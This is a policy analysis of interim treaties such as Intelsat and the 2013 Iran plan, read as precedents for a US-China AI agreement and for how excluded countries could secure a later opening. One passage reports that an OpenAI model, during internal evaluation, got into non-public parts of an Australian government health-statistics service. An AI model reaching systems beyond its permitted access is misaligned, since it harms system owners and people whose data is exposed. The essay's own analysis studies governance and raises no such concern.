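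The agreement set a second timetable, for removing Comsat as manager. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within a year and report within four. The assembly had to choose a structure within five years, and a director general had to be in office by the end of 1976. Comsat's contract ended after six years whether or not the members had agreed on anything else. The default now worked against Comsat, whose term as manager ended in 1979 as planned.

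Members gained a limited right to develop the technology separately. Any country planning a regional system for international traffic had to consult the assembly about possible harm to Intelsat, but the assembly could only make recommendations. Delegates still argued over what a failed vote would mean. A letter in the U.S. State Department records discusses the view that a proposal with less than two-thirds support would count as rejected. The writer wanted the text clarified because the interpretation affected assurances Washington had given European governments.

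The new assembly gave smaller countries only limited power. Each government had one vote there, and the assembly could amend the agreement, but its views on general policy did not bind the board. O'Connell had wanted it to resemble a shareholders' meeting, and on daily business it did. Groups of at least five small investors from one region could share a seat on the board regardless of how much they had invested, but there could be at most five such seats. Poor countries probably benefited most from the rule that every user paid the same rates for the same service.

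The United States kept the headquarters in Washington and the largest single vote. It had also used its early majority to get geostationary satellites chosen, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Comsat managed the system for more than fourteen years. The director general then had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", which Washburn expected to keep Comsat employed for much longer.

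Much of the loss fell on Comsat rather than on the government that had made the promise. Washburn had the impression that Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, took the outcome as a personal defeat. The government got a large, working organisation with the United States as its biggest member. A government can probably keep a promise more easily when someone else bears most of the loss.

### Iran: six months at a time

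The six powers that later concluded the 2015 deal agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with Iran in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The European Union's foreign policy chief and Iran's foreign minister, Ashton and Zarif (2013), announced a six-month first step and a "strong commitment" to negotiate a final agreement. An EU explanation reprinted in Iran Watch's *E3/EU +3 Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2014) calls the plan an interim agreement.

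Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It had to dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20 percent and turn the rest into oxide for reactor fuel. It could not install more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or start up idle ones, and it halted major work on a reactor at Arak. Inspectors received daily access to its two enrichment plants. But Iran kept its centrifuges, and about 10,000 of them went on enriching uranium to 5 percent or less.

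In return the six powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars, and stopped pressing Iran's customers to buy less oil. They released $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen oil money in eight instalments between February and July 2014. Two instalments depended on Iran's progress in diluting its stock. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, and Iran had something like $100 billion abroad that it could not freely use, so it still had a strong reason to want a final deal.

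Most of these steps were easy to undo. Governments could reimpose the suspended sanctions, and Iran could restart the idle machines. The released money could not be recovered, but each instalment was small enough that neither side risked much by going first. Iran would have needed some time to replace the diluted uranium.

The parties could renew the plan only by mutual consent, and they aimed to start carrying out a final agreement within a year. In July 2014 they extended it to November, and in November to the end of June 2015. Iran continued to receive about $700 million a month and took further steps, such as turning some of its oxide into reactor fuel. Critics, particularly in Israel and the US Congress, warned that repeated renewal would make the interim plan permanent. More than half the Senate sponsored a bill threatening new sanctions, and President Obama said he would veto it.

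After a few more extensions of several days each, the parties concluded the full deal on 14 July 2015. The interim measures continued until the deal took effect in January 2016, about fourteen months after the target.

The critics were wrong about how long the interim plan would last, but they had a better case on its content. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, yet the plan provided that a final deal would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". The parties agreed that nothing was settled until everything was, much as the superpowers had agreed that SALT I would not prejudice later limits. But once the six powers had accepted some enrichment in principle, they would have found it very hard to go back to demanding none, just as Carter could not undo the Soviet lead in heavy missiles.

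The full deal required much larger concessions from both sides. Iran agreed to roughly halve its working centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions. The limits on Iran, however, had their own end dates.

### Conditions for replacement

Four conditions seem to have helped. The table compares these two cases with the SALT I freeze and the NPT's first twenty-five years.

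| Condition | Intelsat | Joint Plan of Action | SALT I freeze | NPT to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work due before the final date | A report and a conference, each with a deadline | Inspections and payments, and a fresh decision every few months | Talks with no dated steps | Reviews that did not have to produce anything |
| Leaders needed the other side | Every year | Yes, to keep enrichment frozen | Each needed the other's restraint | For inspections and, in 1995, votes |
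| Leaders wanted more than the interim deal gave them | Only a little | Yes | Yes | Mainly permanence |
| Steps small enough to reverse | No, but members kept their own programmes | Mostly | Mostly | Hard to reverse |

Intelsat's interim agreement set deadlines for steps that could be taken before anyone had agreed on the outcome, such as the committee's report and the United States' invitations to a conference. Once the conference was in session with competing drafts, no government could claim that the time was not right, as governments did with the UN Charter review. The final date slipped, so the intermediate deadlines seem to have started the negotiation rather than finished it. The Iran plan would lapse unless both sides renewed it, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement would continue by default. The parties replaced both, so the default rule alone cannot explain success.

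**Dependence on the other side.** The United States needed Intelsat's members to keep building ground stations and sending traffic. The six powers needed Iran to limit its centrifuges and admit inspectors, and Iran needed them to release its money. Neither side could get what it wanted at the signing and then ignore the other. At the NPT conference, by contrast, the nuclear powers needed the other members' votes only once.

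**A leader that wants more.** This condition fits Iran well. American officials thought that, under the interim plan, Iran could still make enough material for one bomb in two to three months, and they wanted at least a year. The condition fits Intelsat poorly, because the United States liked the interim terms and wanted to keep most of them. Forethought gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the United States cared most about the early choices and could accept losing influence once it had made them. A leader may therefore accept replacement either because the interim deal gave it too little or because it already has what it mainly wanted.

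Intelsat's steps were not literally reversible, because nobody could take back a satellite in orbit. Article IX protected investments instead, and a member could withdraw on three months' notice, though it still had to pay its debts. Membership did not oblige the Europeans to stop work on their own satellites, and their bargaining position improved while they waited. Iran likewise kept its centrifuges. In both cases, the side waiting for the full agreement could still harm the other side's interests if it never came. This leverage is probably the most important thing the two cases share, and the NPT's non-nuclear members had largely given it up.

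SALT I only partly fits this list. It met most of the conditions, and the superpowers negotiated a successor, SALT II, but the Senate never approved it. The 2015 Iran deal replaced a 2013 interim agreement. Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and opponents in Congress lacked the votes to stop it. This easier route to approval helped the deal take effect, but it also made the deal easier for the next president to abandon.

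### How far the two cases carry over

Intelsat was a commercial service, and each new member brought traffic and money, so the United States gained from opening it up in a way it would not gain from sharing a weapon. The permanent agreement did not apply to separate satellites used only for national security, and the American armed forces had their own. The United States gave up control of a telephone and television network but kept its military technology and its rockets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites Intelsat in proposing an interim arrangement for advanced AI with a binding duty to renegotiate, but the comparison is weaker if advanced AI is also a decisive military technology.

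The six powers negotiated the Iran plan with Iran, to limit its nuclear programme rather than to share their own. The plan therefore differed from a deal between leaders that outsiders hope to join. Israel and the Gulf monarchies were the nearest equivalent to outsiders.

One promise to Iran did resemble a leader's promise to open up later, because the six powers had to keep it only at the end. Once Iran had carried out the final deal for its full term, they would end its special status and treat its nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear member of the NPT. The final deal broke down long before then.

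## What a two-power AI deal might look like and whom it would exclude

No agreement between the United States and China limits what either may build in AI. By early December 2026 they had a dialogue, a plan for a channel to warn each other of incidents, and an understanding about military use that officials have described only orally. These arrangements require nothing of other countries. Researchers have drafted much larger agreements that would place requirements on them, and some of these drafts contain dates.

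### What exists in December 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (July 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks, arguing that they would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

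Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and open a channel for AI incidents. The published text on these two commitments is three sentences long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the American and Chinese versions side by side. The American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Neither passage includes a duration, a notice period for withdrawal or a duty to negotiate further.

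The two governments can set time limits when they want to. At the same summit, they extended their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The governments also did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody outside the talks knew which events would justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not announced who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

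*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the business site Huxiu, describes the kind of event that might qualify. It retells a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped it. CNN published the story two days before the September talks, and the commentary infers a connection from the dates, which neither government has confirmed. The commentary also reports that China wants reciprocity and does not want Washington alone to decide what counts as a serious threat.

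### What November produced

The two sides described different agendas for the November exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

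The commentary account 玉渊谭天, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more demanding list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should follow if a government failed to report one. The account also said that more countries' voices should be heard. The people it spoke to said the September talks had been too short, so the specific questions had to wait for November.

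On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting includes no specific mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The three-way summit with Putin that day brought no new agreement on advanced technology either (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). By early December neither government seems to have published any result from the November exchange or clarified whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange.

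The only reported result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two slightly different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. A drone that selects a single target on its own would break the first rule but might comply with the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

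President Biden and Xi made a similar statement in November 2024 that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. No text of the Shenzhen understanding is public, so it has no known duration, and either government could drop it without notice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, the two powers' arrangement lacks what a stopgap needs. They have promised no successor, set no deadline beyond a meeting, and included no clause that outsiders could rely on. These gaps would be serious in an agreement that restrained other countries, but they do outsiders little harm in an arrangement for exchanging views and warnings, unless the two governments later build something larger on the same terms.

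### Three proposals and their clocks

Researchers have been more ambitious than governments. Three proposals explicitly address what should follow an early arrangement, and in each, a different event would start the next stage.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous AI development while letting people keep using today's safe systems. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 used. Developers could carry out training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. The coalition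 would track AI chips to verify compliance.

The halt is meant to last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, and the draft sets no end date. A member may withdraw on twelve months' notice, on grounds taken almost directly from the NPT, but during those months it must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build the forbidden systems. A state that withdraws would therefore still not be free to race, which closes a gap that the NPT left open.

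Since the MIRI agreement would never expire, its members would have to amend it or agree to relax it before anyone could resume development. Whoever can block that decision can prolong the halt. This default favours safety, but it also favours any government content with the world as it was at the signing. The standard, that development should be safe, resembles the "adequate" controls of the Baruch Plan. People disagree sharply about what would make superintelligence safe, so a leading state that wanted to delay could cite respected experts who were not yet satisfied.

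Forethought, the research organisation whose Intelsat study the previous section used, has drafted a different kind of treaty, in which the United States would lead a group of democracies and China would not be a founder. Its terms are explicitly interim, and it requires definitive arrangements in 2045 or five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do, whichever comes sooner.

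If AGI arrived in 2030, the date would be 2035. If it arrived after 2040, or if nobody ever agreed that it had arrived, the date would be 2045. A fixed year is useful because leaders cannot dispute it, whereas they could dispute whether AGI had arrived, since companies and researchers use the term for quite different levels of ability.

The five-year wait is harder to defend. Suppose members signed in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2030. With the invented figures from the earlier illustration, the outsiders' penalty would fall to about 25 by 2035 (150 × 0.8⁸), while the gain from staying closed would be 100. The direction is plausible, because the group that controls AGI might pull furthest ahead in the years just after it arrives. Members of an AGI project would need some equivalent of the satellites that Intelsat's members were building.

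The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought has proposed instead that governments call an international convention when AI reaches an agreed capability threshold. It would meet when the decisions matter, and earlier than a conference five years after AGI. This is a considerable advantage if outsiders' leverage shrinks quickly, because they would negotiate before losing most of it.

Its weakness is that somebody has to notice when a model crosses the threshold. A model's developer usually tests it first, and may use it internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it. A government that wanted to avoid the convention could dispute the test or keep the result secret.

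| Proposal | What starts the next stage | How a leader could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | A judgement that development can proceed safely | By demanding more evidence of safety |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | By denying that AGI has arrived, though only until 2045 |
| MacAskill's convention | AI reaches an agreed threshold | By controlling the tests or hiding the model |

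A capability threshold and a calendar date would work better together than either alone, and Forethought's clause already loosely combines them. In all three proposals, though, the trigger determines only when the members should talk or decide. If they then fail to agree, the default rule applies, and a treaty that copied Intelsat's default would leave the United States in charge during the deadlock.

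### The argument that two powers would keep control

The fear that a deal between Washington and Beijing would harden into a duopoly rests on a chain of claims:

1. The United States and China hold most of the computing power that frontier AI requires.
2. The two cannot trust a limit on frontier AI unless it also restrains everyone else.
3. Countries that accept the restraint will come to depend on the two for advanced AI.
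4. The two control the deal, so they will decide whether and when to revise it.
5. A deal signed as a stopgap will therefore tend to leave them in control.

The evidence for the first claim, about computing power, is good, though it rests on partial data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Their dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total, and governments and companies have built a great deal since. On these figures, the United States had five times China's share, and all other countries together had about a tenth of the total.

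Washington is trying to keep it that way. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he ranked in Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China's own chipmakers were probably "many years behind". He has an interest in stressing the gap. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened access further, including for Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad.

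Other countries matter more to the supply of chips than to their use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily replace these suppliers in a year or two. The United States kept negotiating with Intelsat's members because it depended on them in a similar way, but only a handful of countries have this kind of leverage over chips, and most of them rely on American protection. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria have no comparable input to withhold.

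Whether a two-power deal would restrain everyone depends on what it limits. An incident channel would restrain nobody. If other countries were far enough behind, a limit on training could also leave them unrestrained for a time, as SALT I left Britain and France free to build submarines.

The two powers could ignore other countries at the signing, but not for long if those countries could soon build dangerous models themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model takes 30 units of computing power, a middle-sized country can assemble 1 unit, and better methods cut the requirement to a third of its previous level each year. The requirement falls to 10 units after one year, 3.3 after two and 1.1 after three, so the country could build the model after a little more than three years. If its own computing power also doubled every year, it would need about two years.

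The argument tends to leave out the effect on bargaining. The leaders' need for other countries' cooperation would grow over those years, so an outsider that signed away its rights on the first day would get less for them than if it had waited. The leaders would prefer early signatures, just as the superpowers sought to have other countries renounce nuclear weapons through the NPT in 1968, before most of them could have built a bomb.

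The two powers might also try to restrain states that have not signed. MIRI's draft lets the coalition take protective measures, including force as a last resort, against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. This would conflict with the Vienna Convention's principle that a treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If that is right, there is a strong case for restraining outsiders, and also for giving them a say in how it is done.

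The third claim, about dependence, holds better for a joint project than for a halt. If two powers develop advanced AI together and forbid others to do so, their lead grows every year, and anyone else who wants the results must ask the two powers for them. A genuine halt stops the two powers as well, so they keep the lead they had when it began, much as the nuclear powers kept their bombs, but do not add to it.

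Even under a halt, the leaders would retain the largest stocks of chips, the best existing models and the people who know how to resume. A country that had dismantled its own effort would be slower to restart. Models that anyone can already download would somewhat reduce that country's dependence on the leaders, as would a right to keep running them.

The claim that the powers in control of an agreement also control its revision has the strongest historical support, since the NPT's text survived 1995 unchanged and the conference to review the UN Charter never met. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other almost everywhere during the Cold War and still produced a joint draft of the NPT, because both wanted fewer nuclear states. That precedent weakens the usual objection that rivals as bitter as today's two powers could never run the world together.

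The United States and China disagree in public about whom to include. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that governments needed shared rules and technical standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

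China is an advocate for outsiders, at least for now. As the weaker of the two leaders, it has a reason to want more countries in the negotiations, particularly if it expects many of them to take its side. But outsiders would be unwise to rely on this support, which could fade if China caught up or got a deal it liked. Soviet and American interests similarly converged on keeping others out.

Together, the claims imply that a lasting duopoly is likely if the deal restrains everyone, develops the technology further and has no default rule that puts the leaders at any disadvantage. They apply much less to a halt with equal limits, and hardly at all to the modest arrangements that exist today.

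### The case for beginning with two

People who favour starting with a deal between the two powers argue that if the danger comes from a race, the racers have to stop it, and that a conference of every government could take years that the world may not have. MIRI's proposal follows this reasoning in a plan in which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. American officials made a similar choice when they founded Intelsat.

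In that case, the same decision produced both the speed and the exclusion. Accepting exclusion for the sake of speed might still be worthwhile in an emergency, but it strengthens the case for settling at the start what latecomers will receive, while the founders still want their support.

A second camp wants only a modest dialogue. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even this. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thought after the September summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make relations more durable. Bessent, who wants warnings and shared testing methods, seems to belong here too. He has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the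 best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The modest approach has the merit of taking nothing from outsiders, since a hotline gives its two members no power over anyone else's laboratories. It also does nothing to slow the race, so those who think the race is the main danger find it inadequate. Both sides of that dispute could accept a hotline, but its supporters should not describe it as a step towards arms control unless the governments write down the next step.

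Even a hotline between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries that an AI incident might affect. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not part of the hotline, and although the United States could tell it about such an incident separately, the September text does not require that.

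### Middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud-computing companies). For middle powers such as Canada, having to buy AI on terms set by a foreign government or company is a greater danger than lacking it.

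*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers move first by forming their own coalition, verifying each other's restraint and putting growing pressure on the superpowers to accept the same rules. But the superpowers could retaliate against members one at a time. The coalition would have to include the countries that supply chipmaking equipment and memory, which have the most to lose.

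Which countries are excluded depends on the proposal. A US-led group of democracies could include Canada or Japan but would leave out China, while a deal between the US and China would leave out Canada and Japan. Most African and Latin American countries would be outside both at first. A government that objects to "a duopoly" may therefore be content with an exclusive group that includes it.

### China's fear of a permanent second place

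A freeze at current levels would look to Beijing much as the 1922 naval ratio came to look to the Japanese navy. Using the supercomputer shares of 2025 as if they were exact, and dividing the world's total into 100 units, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody freezes at the present level | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| No country may have more than 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
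| No single training run may use more than 1 | up to 75 runs at once | up to 15 runs at once | up to 10 runs at once |

The first rule writes American superiority into the treaty. The United States would almost certainly reject the second, since it would have to switch off or destroy four-fifths of its capacity. The third, the form MIRI's limit takes, treats every country alike on paper. It would stop the United States from using its extra chips to train a larger model, but not from running many more copies of its existing models.

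An equal rule of this kind seems the most promising for a two-power deal, because neither government would have to sign a document that ranked it second. SALT I ran into trouble in Congress because of its unequal launcher totals, even though the Americans had more warheads.

Whether a freeze harms China also depends on what would happen without one, and people disagree about that. The commentary on Huxiu treats the gap between American and Chinese models as nearly closed. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. With that lead, users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. But these votes are a weak test of the abilities that would matter most in a race, and both countries have released stronger models since.

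If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, a freeze might protect China from falling further back, and Beijing should want one sooner than Washington does. If the commentary is right, a freeze would stop China just before it caught up. Chinese officials may not know which is true. That uncertainty would normally favour a short agreement followed by renegotiation, as in Koremenos's model, but only if the gap does not widen in the meantime. American chip controls are meant to widen it, and, according to the same commentary, the American trade negotiator kept them off the agenda in September.

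Forethought's draft treaty raises the problem more directly. It would begin without China and promise definitive arrangements later, which would ask Beijing to wait while a coalition of its rivals built AGI. By Fearon's reasoning, Beijing would have a motive to sabotage the project or accelerate its own, and a promise of talks in 2045 would do little to remove that motive. The draft's defenders could answer that a project shared among democracies is safer than a single national one, and that China would be no better off if the United States built AGI alone. Even if both points are true, they give Beijing no reason to hold back.

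### What opening up would mean

People who say that a deal should "open up" can easily confuse the four things outsiders might receive. For AI, these differ considerably in how much the leaders would give up by granting them and how easily the leaders could take them back.

Benefits are the easiest thing for a leader to offer other countries. It could give them cheap access to advanced models, a share of the profits or help with medical research. It could also cut off access to the models within minutes, because they would run on its own machines. A country that received only these benefits would be a customer, even if the terms were generous.

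Taking part in verification gives outsiders information and some power to embarrass the two powers. Inspectors from neutral countries could check chip inventories or witness tests, and Washington and Beijing might each prefer them to the other's inspectors. But verification could be as one-sided as it is under the NPT if an AI agreement monitored small countries' chips but not the two powers' laboratories.

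Outsiders could vote on a budget or on the rules for new members and still have no say over the limits themselves. The votes worth having are on changing the limits, on declaring that a threshold has been reached, and on what happens if the members disagree. The NPT's members had a one-time vote of that last kind, which they used in 1995.

The right to develop advanced AI is the hardest to grant and the hardest to withdraw, since a country that has learned how to train a model cannot unlearn it. Granting the right widely would be fairer, but it would conflict with the purpose of a safety agreement. If advanced AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, letting twenty countries build it would be worse than letting two, and a halt that ended with every country free to build it would have achieved little. Supporters of a halt therefore have a principled reason to refuse this right, which is awkward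 because the same refusal would suit a government that only wanted to keep its monopoly.

One way to tell whether the leaders want restraint or a monopoly is to look at what they give up themselves. A government that accepts the same ban it imposes on others, under the same inspectors, is asking for restraint. If it keeps developing the technology while the agreement holds others back, it is seeking a monopoly, and outsiders would have good reason to insist on a vote before they accept anything else.

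The September text contains none of the four. Xinhua's announcement of it, like the White House's version, mentions only the two countries, their exchange of views and their channel. The list in the state broadcaster's account comes closest, because it calls for more countries to be heard, but it does not call for them to have a vote.

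## Ways to make an AI deal open up on time

The United States and China could set a date in an AI agreement for letting other countries in, then ignore it when it came. In the earlier numerical example, staying closed is worth 100 to the leaders, and the outsiders can impose a penalty of 150, which shrinks by a fifth each year. A promise to open is therefore believable only if the date falls within about 1.8 years. Negotiators have at least seven devices that could make a later date believable. Some raise the penalty or slow its decline, and others make stalling harder. The figures are still invented and show only the direction and rough size of each effect.

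### A default that opens

Most treaties either expire or continue if the parties don't reach a new agreement. An AI agreement could instead require that on a set date outsiders automatically receive what they were promised, unless the outsiders agree to wait. The leaders in AI would then have to break the agreement openly to exclude them, whereas in most of the earlier cases those with the advantage could keep others out just by prolonging negotiations.

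In the model, the latest believable date for opening up is 1.8 years away if outsiders are certain to penalize a refusal. If the leaders can disguise a refusal as a delay, and outsiders respond only three times in four, the expected penalty starts at 112.5 and the latest believable date is about six months away. Making a breach obvious restores the 1.8 years, and any damage to the leaders' reputation would move the date later still.

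Comsat's management of Intelsat is a fair test of fixed end dates. Comsat stayed in charge for as long as talks on a permanent agreement dragged on, but it left on schedule once its contract had an end date.

An AI agreement could automate some promises more easily than others. A voting rule can change on a set day because the body that counts the votes applies the new rule. Access to a model is harder to automate because the leaders own the machines and would have to switch it on. Opening by default is therefore a stronger guarantee for voting rights than for benefits such as model access.

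Special chips might narrow the gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that checks each computation against a set of rules. The rules would expire after a limited time, for example three months, and the chip would then lock or fall back on stricter basic rules unless designated governments signed an update.

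In the arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and workable, every approving government must sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing ones. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. If the approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states, the first two could extend closed rules forever, three months at a time. To prevent this, the bloc would need its own veto over extensions.

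### Opening in dated steps

The leaders could also open in stages, each with its own date. With five equal steps, they would give up a fifth of their advantage, or 20, at each one. If outsiders would impose their whole penalty for one missed step, the last step is believable up to about nine years out, because 150 × 0.8⁹ is roughly 20. If they would impose only a fifth of the penalty, it falls in proportion to what the leaders gain by missing the step, so the limit stays at 1.8 years.

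Even if missing any step brings the full penalty, the steps cannot all come late. Leaders who skip the first step and accept the penalty have no reason to carry out the other four, so they compare the penalty with what they would gain by skipping all five. The table ignores discounting between steps, which would allow slightly later dates.

| Step | What the leaders keep by stopping here | Latest believable date (years) |
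|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.0 |

Outsiders may be unwilling to cut off trade over one missed instalment out of five. Leaders who expect them to hesitate can miss one, wait, and then miss another. The 2013 interim deal with Iran avoided this problem because most of its steps were small and reversible and the main sanctions stayed in place until the final agreement.

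Many steps in an AI agreement would be hard to reverse. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two parties who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, so each can punish cheating only by refusing to go further. They cannot move to full cooperation at once, because there would be nothing left to withhold. In one of their examples, each side loses half the square of its own level and gains the other side's level, and the discount factor is 0.8. The best level for both is 1. They start at 0.4, rise to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and approach 0.8 but never pass it.

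Outsiders should therefore give up their own programmes in stages, each matched to a step by the leaders. The NPT's non-nuclear members, by contrast, renounced the bomb on the day they joined. Outsiders should also ask for the most valuable concession early, since the leaders may never finish opening the deal. Leaders would probably prefer to begin with benefits and leave votes until last.

Early steps can also strengthen later ones. Chisik (1998) models gradual trade agreements in which countries specialise and invest in serving each other, so breaking off trade becomes more expensive every year. But with AI, the outsiders might do most of the investing. If their hospitals and firms came to run on the leaders' models, the outsiders would hurt themselves more by punishing the leaders, and their threats would be less believable.

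### Triggers that an outside body certifies

A trigger ties the opening to an event, such as an AI system passing an agreed test. In the model, the trigger changes the opening date itself, so outsiders can claim their share before they lose most of their leverage.

Intelsat's interim agreement had a trigger of this kind. The deadline for the committee's report depended on when the satellite system started operating, with a fixed date as a backstop. Anyone could see whether the satellites worked, but governments could have argued indefinitely over whether the Baruch Plan's controls were "adequate".

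*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) compares conditions for relaxing a limit on the computing power used to train AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but inaccurate, because it may arrive before anyone has dealt with the risks. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a more accurate condition but harder to verify. Finke puts accuracy first, assuming that the signatories take the risks seriously and want the benefits. Outsiders would probably put verification first, because the leaders hold most of the evidence.

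Finke asks when signatories should relax a limit, not when they should admit others, but the conditions for both could be manipulated in the same ways. Companies with money at stake would try to get the condition met in either case. A party that wanted to keep the limits could stage AI incidents to suggest that the world was not ready.

Who applies the test therefore matters as much as the test itself. A certifying panel would need members the leaders did not choose, a budget they could not cut, and access to models before release. Access is the hardest of these to obtain. If a leader refuses it, the agreement should treat the threshold as passed, because otherwise hiding a model would be the easiest way to keep the deal closed. A leader could still train a model the panel never heard of, so a trigger also needs a latest date, as Intelsat's had.

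### Hostages

A hostage is something of value that the leaders place where they will lose it if they break their promise. It adds a fixed amount to the penalty, one that need not shrink over time. If the hostage is worth 50, the outsiders have to supply only the other 50. Their penalty falls to 50 after about 4.9 years, so that becomes the latest believable date.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They think that spending money to show good intentions would achieve little, because a government that planned to break its word would spend the money too. Assets held by a third party are more promising, because the government recovers them only if it keeps its word. It is hard to decide when to return the assets, how large they must be, and how to stop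 a much stronger United States from taking them back.

Deciding when to return the assets poses a problem similar to that of the Iran snapback, which the European governments used just before they would have lost it. Once the assets are returned, the promise has no collateral behind it. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could keep using the chips remotely, so the chips would never have to be returned, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the deal. If outsiders could keep the seized chips, they would also receive some compensation.

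Another possible hostage is the model itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which contains its draft treaty, proposes nine founding members, including the United States. The project would encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and distribute parts of them among the founders. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

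These measures would protect the other founders if Washington tried to take over the project, but not countries that held no part of the key. In a two-power deal, splitting the key between Washington and Beijing would protect each from the other but would not protect a third country such as Brazil.

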